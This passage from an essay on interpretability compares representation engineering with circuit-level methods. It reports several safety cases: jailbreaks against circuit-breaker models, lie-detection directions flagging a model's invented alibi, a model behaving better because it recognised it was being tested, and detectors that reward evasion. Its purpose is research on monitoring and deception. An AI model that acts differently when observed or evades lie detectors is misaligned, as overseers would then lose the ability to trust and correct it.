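Hendrycks and Hiscott contrast this with what representation engineering has achieved, including unlearning dangerous knowledge and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The jailbreak method, which Zou describes in a talk, identifies representations that lead to harmful answers and trains the model so that its processing breaks down when they occur. It is called circuit breaking, but it doesn't involve circuits in the mechanistic sense. In a public competition run by Zou's company, Gray Swan AI, contestants jailbroke all 25 of the other models within about an hour,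 while some of the company's own Cygnet models were still unbroken after a month. Contestants could only send prompts, and Zou expected that someone with access to the weights could probably break those models too. This was still a kind of practical success that circuit research couldn't match at the time. It shows that activations make good training targets, which is a claim about controlling models more than about understanding them.

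Potts replies that interpretability has improved models, for instance when the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, helped researchers design better architectures. But Potts concedes the point on safety, where it applies to both top-down and bottom-up work. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, studying circuits or activations played no part. Nanda acknowledged in 2023 that mechanistic work wasn't yet useful outside interpretability, and has since described, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a move away from ambitious reverse engineering. This record supports putting less effort into complete explanations, but it doesn't show that representations are the only alternative.

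### Concepts nobody thought to look for

LAT starts with a concept the researcher already has. But a model may use concepts that no researcher would put in a prompt, and at least one such case is well understood.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers trained on modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The networks turn the numbers into angles, rather than memorising a table or adding and then subtracting 12 when the total gets too large. On the clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2.

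In general, for numbers a and b and a modulus p, the network represents a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/p for a few values of k, and does the same for b. Trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y let it combine the two angles by multiplication. It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Adding up the scores for several values of k makes the right answer stand out from near misses.

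A researcher who searched the activations for "carrying" or "total above 12" could have missed this entirely. Understanding the algorithm also explained grokking, a puzzling pattern in which these networks first do well only on their training examples and then, much later, seem to learn the general rule suddenly. Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to measure progress inside the network and found that the general solution had developed gradually before the sudden improvement. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) returns to the task and finds similar structure in the outputs, which it takes as strong evidence that the network has internalised a model of modular addition.

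Zou and colleagues' answer to this worry was that LAT needs no labels, so human labels can't bias the result, which they thought important for finding superhuman concepts. But the prompt still specifies the concept. The network in the example is tiny and does only one thing. Its solution is also weak evidence for starting from neurons rather than representations, because rotation around a circle is a very clear case of movement through a representational space. The example does show the risk of deciding in advance what the representations will be about.

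### Structure in the data

Researchers may find a clear pattern in the activations that the model doesn't use. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, but it processes them separately. The curve will show up in the activations, and an analyst could easily mistake it for a feature of the model.

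Bushnaq gave a more intuitive version in the comments on the 2023 dialogue, using the example of a model that draws animals. The model's first half turns a request into fifty numbers for things like size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever the numbers describe. An SAE trained on the second half might find a "giraffe" feature and an "elephant" feature. But no part of that half is specific to giraffes, and with the right fifty numbers it would draw a unicorn even if it had no unicorns in its training data. A commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models are different because they can do a vast number of tasks but do only about one at a time. SAEs might then sensibly separate the tasks, even if they describe each one badly.

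LAT is open to the same objection. Two prompts that differ in honesty also differ in their words, so their activations would differ whether or not the model used the difference. One way to check is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, like the test that saliency maps failed. Sam Marks, Aaron Mueller and David Bau did this with SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small language model. With random weights, the most interesting features only detected particular tokens, and most features made no sense. Features from the trained model looked much better, so the SAEs were not merely describing the text.

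The more common reply is to intervene on the model, as in the manipulation and termination tests from the 2023 paper. The Apollo researchers answered that steering can't show that researchers have found the right direction, because a direction close to one the model uses would also have an effect. They would include information about the model's own computation from the start, perhaps by decomposing its weights. Their criticism applies to any method that studies a layer's activations in isolation, including both SAEs and LAT, so it doesn't favour the bottom-up camp as a whole.

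### A lie in the text, or a lie to come

Greenblatt worried that a dishonesty direction might track lies in the preceding text rather than the model's own intention to lie. The neuroscience behind the 2023 paper includes a strict version of this worry. For Barack and Krakauer, a pattern of brain activity counts as a representation only if it is about something and can be right or wrong. Representations also combine with each other, and the animal uses them to produce behaviour. Most importantly, they are detachable, meaning they can occur without their usual cause. Finding neurons that respond whenever a monkey sees a picture of an aeroplane is not enough to show this. One would also want to find the same pattern when someone plans a flight or tells a story about a holiday, with no aeroplane in sight.

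Changing the honesty direction changes what the model says, which is good evidence that the model uses it. Detachment is harder to establish. Zou and colleagues sensibly use separate prompts for judging a text and for lying, but the prompts for lying explicitly ask for dishonesty, so the input still contains the usual cause, text about dishonesty.

Zou's talk has some better evidence. The model's internal reading of truth changes little when the prompt contains misleading text, so it doesn't just reflect the surrounding text. In another example, a user asks what the model would tell the police if it had killed someone and didn't want to get caught. The model claims to have been at home, and the detector reacts, although nobody told the model to lie. Still, the question strongly encourages a lie, and the detector is reading the answer as the model writes it. The detector also reacts when the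 model is asked who was president in 2030 and makes up a name. Zou calls that lying too, but the model may be guessing without trying to deceive anyone. The direction may track something broader, such as saying things without good grounds.

A better test would give a model a reason to lie without mentioning honesty, and measure activation along the direction before the model has written anything. If that activation predicted which answers would be lies, and stayed low when the model was only quoting someone else's lie, the direction would be much closer to what Barack and Krakauer mean by a representation.

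## Whether the division holds, and how researchers choose

"Top-down" covers three choices that researchers can make separately:

- Unit: study single components, such as a neuron or an attention head, or patterns across a whole population of them.
- Order: name a concept and then look for it in the model, or find a component and then work out what it does.
- Aim: predict and control what the model does, or explain the mechanism behind it.

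The three choices can be made separately. The honesty direction and the GPT-2 name circuit differ on all three, but other well-known methods share some choices with each.

| Method | Unit | Order | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 name circuit | Attention heads | Component first | Mechanism |
| Honesty direction | Layer-wide pattern | Concept first | Prediction and control |
| SAE features | Layer-wide pattern | Component first | Either |
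| Function vectors | Attention heads | Concept first | Control |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is a direction across a whole layer, like the honesty direction. But researchers name it only after training, by reading the texts that activate it. SAE research therefore uses the top-down unit of study but follows the bottom-up order of finding a feature first and naming it afterward. Hendrycks and Hiscott counted the disappointing results of SAEs against mechanistic interpretability, but those results are weak evidence on whether to study populations or single components.

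SAEs don't reveal a model's mechanisms by themselves, either. Sharkey and colleagues point out that SAEs describe the activations that go into and come out of the mechanisms, while the mechanisms are in the weights and nonlinear functions. The description also leaves out a lot of information. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

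### Function vectors and in-context vectors

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", it will probably continue with "small". To make a function vector for this task, researchers find the attention heads that contribute most to the right answer and add up those heads' average outputs. Adding the vector to the model's activations can then make the model give opposites without examples in the prompt. Researchers get the vector from particular heads, as in circuit research, but they use it to steer the model.

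Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, compared function vectors with in-context vectors in the 7B version of LLaMA-2-Chat. In-context vectors come from the difference in activations between contrasting examples and don't single out any attention heads. Four tasks had precise answers: giving an antonym, giving a synonym, capitalising a word, and naming a country's capital. The others called for a broader change, either making a toxic sentence harmless or continuing a negative sentence in a positive tone.

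Function vectors did better on all four precise tasks, and in-context vectors did better on both broad ones. On the sentiment task, function vectors shifted the model's output in the wrong direction. In-context vectors were less dependable. Their effect varied greatly with the examples used to build them, they stopped working on some tasks when the prompt was ordinary prose, and at high strengths they made the output incoherent.

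Both methods start from a named task and aim at control. They differ in only one of the three choices, the unit, so this result is not a draw between two philosophies of interpretability. The researchers also added function vectors to a single layer, about a third of the way up the model, but added in-context vectors to every layer. Moving the function vectors to a later layer improved their average result on the broad tasks by about 10%, and using two middle layers improved it by up to 21%, so some of the gap may come from where the vectors were added.

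Function vectors tended to work well on tasks where the 20 most important attention heads had a large effect, such as naming capitals, and badly where those heads had a small effect, such as detoxification. Researchers can measure this effect on a new task before deciding whether to work with a few heads or a whole layer.

### How mechanistic researchers redrew the line

Sharkey and colleagues count both approaches as mechanistic interpretability. In what they call reverse engineering, researchers split a network into components and then identify the role of each. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a role, such as representing truthfulness, and look for components that fill it. Sharkey and colleagues define the field as the study of the mechanisms by which networks generalise, and they cite the 2023 paper on representation engineering as an example.

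Sharkey and colleagues also reject the single neuron as the natural unit. Early researchers who studied neurons one at a time were following the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which goes back to Sherrington among others. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and so do many attention heads. Whole layers don't work well either, because they are too coarse and some representations may spread over several of them. Sharkey and colleagues still consider how to divide a network correctly a central open problem. By 2025, then, leading mechanistic researchers had largely come to favor representations over neurons, one of the contrasts in the 2023 table.

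Other researchers have drawn the boundary similarly. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability covers both probing and representation engineering. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that people now often classify probing as mechanistic, although probing is much older than the term.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of it:

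- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research that describes a network's internals
- any research by people from the mechanistic interpretability community
- any interpretability research at all

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, the dominant method for image models in 2020. When the mechanistic interpretability community moved on to language models, it met researchers who had been probing and intervening on such models for years but called their work by other names. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the ambiguity of "mechanistic" reflects this split between communities.

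The honesty direction clearly describes a network's internals. Reading it would not satisfy the causal definition, but steering with it partly does. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most early mechanistic work, including the discovery of induction heads. So whether representation engineering is an alternative to mechanistic interpretability or a branch of it depends mostly on the definition. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to scale down mechanistic interpretability, but under the broader definitions it includes the research they recommend.

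### From a direction to its circuit

In 2026, several groups started with a concept direction and then looked for the components that write it or read it. The simplest version needs only arithmetic. Because the residual stream is a running total, a difference of means is also a sum of differences. *From Stories to Features* (2026) writes the vector for a concept at a given layer as

v = Δe + Σ (a + m)

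where Δe is the difference in the initial token vectors, and a and m are the differences in what the attention and MLP blocks of each earlier layer wrote. In all three models in the study, the MLPs began to write in the direction of the final vector within one layer of the place where steering expressed the concept best. Researchers could use this to choose a layer without trying them all.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) studies conclusions that a model draws while reading its prompt and stores for later use. It identifies individual heads that write these conclusions and heads that read them. In a Llama model, a difference-of-means direction carried 22–23% of the decision, against 2% for the direction from a logistic probe. This agrees with the 2023 utility experiment, in which the best classifier was the worst direction for steering.

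Refusal has been studied in the most detail. Researchers had already found a direction that controls whether chat models decline harmful requests. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) asked how adding a vector in such a direction changes the answer. They compared steered and unsteered runs of three open models and found that about 10% of the connections from the steering layer onwards were enough to recover 85% of the effect. When they froze the attention pattern of every head, steering lost only about 9% of its effect, so it works mainly by changing what the heads copy.

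Cheng and colleagues also compared refusal vectors from three training methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% and were interchangeable. This supports Apollo Research's warning that successful steering doesn't prove researchers have found the right direction, since quite different directions can act through much the same circuit.

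Cheng and colleagues explain how steering works, but the model may behave differently when nobody steers it. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) tested for this difference in Qwen2.5-7B, using refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). For each trait, they looked for a circuit before the direction that produces the reading along it, and a circuit after the direction that carries the effect of steering to the output.

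For refusal, the two approaches fit together well. After the researchers removed the direction from the model, 699 of the 260,956 candidate connections before it were enough to rebuild almost the whole reading along it. In another test, they disabled 3,000 connections, and the model's tendency to refuse collapsed. Restoring only the reading along the direction, a single number at each token of the prompt, recovered 94% of the loss.

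The direction also made the circuit easier to find. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu searched separately for the parts before and after it, and built a circuit of 10,699 connections that reproduced 86% of the refusal signal. A direct search from input to output needed 21,605 connections to produce a fully connected circuit that did as well. However, the smaller circuit passed the full activation vector from one half to the other, so the direction helped mainly by guiding the search. This is still some of the best evidence that the staircase Zou and colleagues imagined can save work.

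The results for sycophancy were different. Steering lowered it from 80.2 to 38.7 on a 100-point scale, and 2,998 connections carried nearly all of that effect. The researchers also compared the model when instructed to be sycophantic with the same model when instructed not to be. Swapping only the activation's component along the direction accounted for 30% of the difference in which answer the model preferred, compared with 49% for swapping everything except that component and 81% for swapping the whole activation vector. Steering along the direction reduces sycophancy substantially, but most of what the instructions change is outside that direction. These results cover one model and two traits, so nobody yet knows which pattern is more common.

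### Choosing by problem

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, ran the best-known test of whether SAEs are worth the effort. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, using 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from different datasets for testing. The test prompts included jailbreaks that were not in the training set and harmless requests that looked harmful. The team expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to perform better on the new datasets because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

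SAE features were worse than an ordinary linear probe at detecting harmful prompts. The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. On Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Even a probe with access to the SAE's whole reconstruction lost 0.04 to 0.05 on the new prompts, so the SAE was discarding relevant information.

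SAEs did help find flaws in the datasets. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers fixed this and similar flaws before training the final probes, so the SAEs helped the probe reach its near-perfect score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws with simpler methods too.

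This result supports naming the concept first when researchers know what they want to detect. It provides little evidence about the choice of unit, since both the probe and the SAE work with directions. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) similarly argues that building a dataset is better when researchers have a clear target, though SAEs are good for discovering things nobody expected.

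The team recommended that more researchers start from a problem by picking an important goal, finding a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it (a "proxy task"), and trying the simplest methods first. The team considered open-ended exploration fine too, but suggested stopping after about two weeks to see whether the findings help with some task.

Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model could tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind notes that the vector might have contained something related to misalignment and caused the bad behaviour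 itself. The team doesn't think that happened here, but anyone using the method should check.

This approach makes the choice between top-down and bottom-up much less important. The team would also use methods that belong to neither, such as reading a model's written reasoning or starting its answer for it with "My secret is". The approach separates using a model's internals from trying to understand its behaviour. Steering Sonnet 4.5 used its internals, but mainly to control it, while reading a model's reasoning is a way to understand it without using its internals.

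### The case for understanding first

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. Ngo argued that the value of the biggest breakthroughs is nearly impossible to foresee, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from incremental work. The team grants that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and wants part of the field to do it. But it expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it.

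Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued for complete understanding a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program with print statements, which each reveal a little but may give a misleading overall picture. Complete understanding is more like using a debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from today's, so a method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Researchers would have a better chance of predicting the failure if they knew why the method worked.

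Gao thinks researchers can measure progress in this work too, by testing whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. The GPT-2 name circuit needed whole heads of 64 channels each, but Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The group does this by training new models with sparse connections, so the gain doesn't yet apply to the models people use.

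One commenter doubted that complete understanding is possible, because it would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could overturn the explanation. The commenter also asked why work that aims only to answer particular questions more reliably should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another commenter defended ambitious work, arguing that developers who optimise against a simple detector reward the model for evading it, and that a deeper understanding might remain reliable for longer.

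I find that last argument stronger than the appeal to Newton, because it identifies a specific way in which simple methods could fail.

### Two questions

Suppose a company wants to know whether a piece of text is deceptive. It makes sense to start from the concept of deception, because the company already knows which concept it cares about and needs a reliable answer more than an explanation. Researchers would derive a direction from matched pairs of honest and misleading texts, test it on kinds of deception missing from the training data, and compare it with simply asking a model whether the text is deceptive.

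Most of the difficulty is in the data. If all the deceptive examples are sales pitches, the probe may learn to detect sales pitches instead of deception. An SAE could help expose this, as it did with the question marks. Google DeepMind adds that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception.

Circuits are useful when researchers want to know why a probe gives a certain score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace the features that make a probe respond to a particular text. When a harassment report quotes abuse, for example, a model may represent the abuse internally and still predict a harmless next word. In Gemma 2 2B, disabling the features that mattered only for a toxicity probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's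 next token. Disabling the features that mattered only for the next token changed that token every time and left the score nearly unchanged at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where disabling the features that mattered only for the probe changed the next token in 25% of cases.

If deception works like toxicity, Greenblatt's worry about lie detectors applies here too. But it matters only to someone monitoring the model itself, because the company is asking about the text.

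Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model adds 36 and 59. A direction that tracks the sum would show that the model has computed 95, but not how. The model might have memorised the answer, carried the one, or used something as unexpected as the rotations in modular addition. The researcher doesn't know in advance which internal concepts the model uses, so it is better to start with the components and see which ones affect the answer.

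The researcher could compare 36 + 59 with 36 + 51, which makes 87 and needs no carrying. If some component signals the carry, copying its output from the second sum into the first should remove the carry and change nothing else. The model should then answer 85, with the right last digit and a tens digit one too low. Few other procedures would produce this mistake. If no component has this effect, the carrying hypothesis is less likely, although backup components could be masking the effect.

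Once carrying is a serious hypothesis, the researcher has a concept to look for and can search for a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one. Finding that direction wouldn't prove that the model adds by carrying. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites a 2025 result that several algorithms can fit the same circuit and several circuits can fit the same algorithm, whether researchers start from the circuit or the algorithm. The researcher would therefore need more sums on which rival algorithms predict different mistakes.
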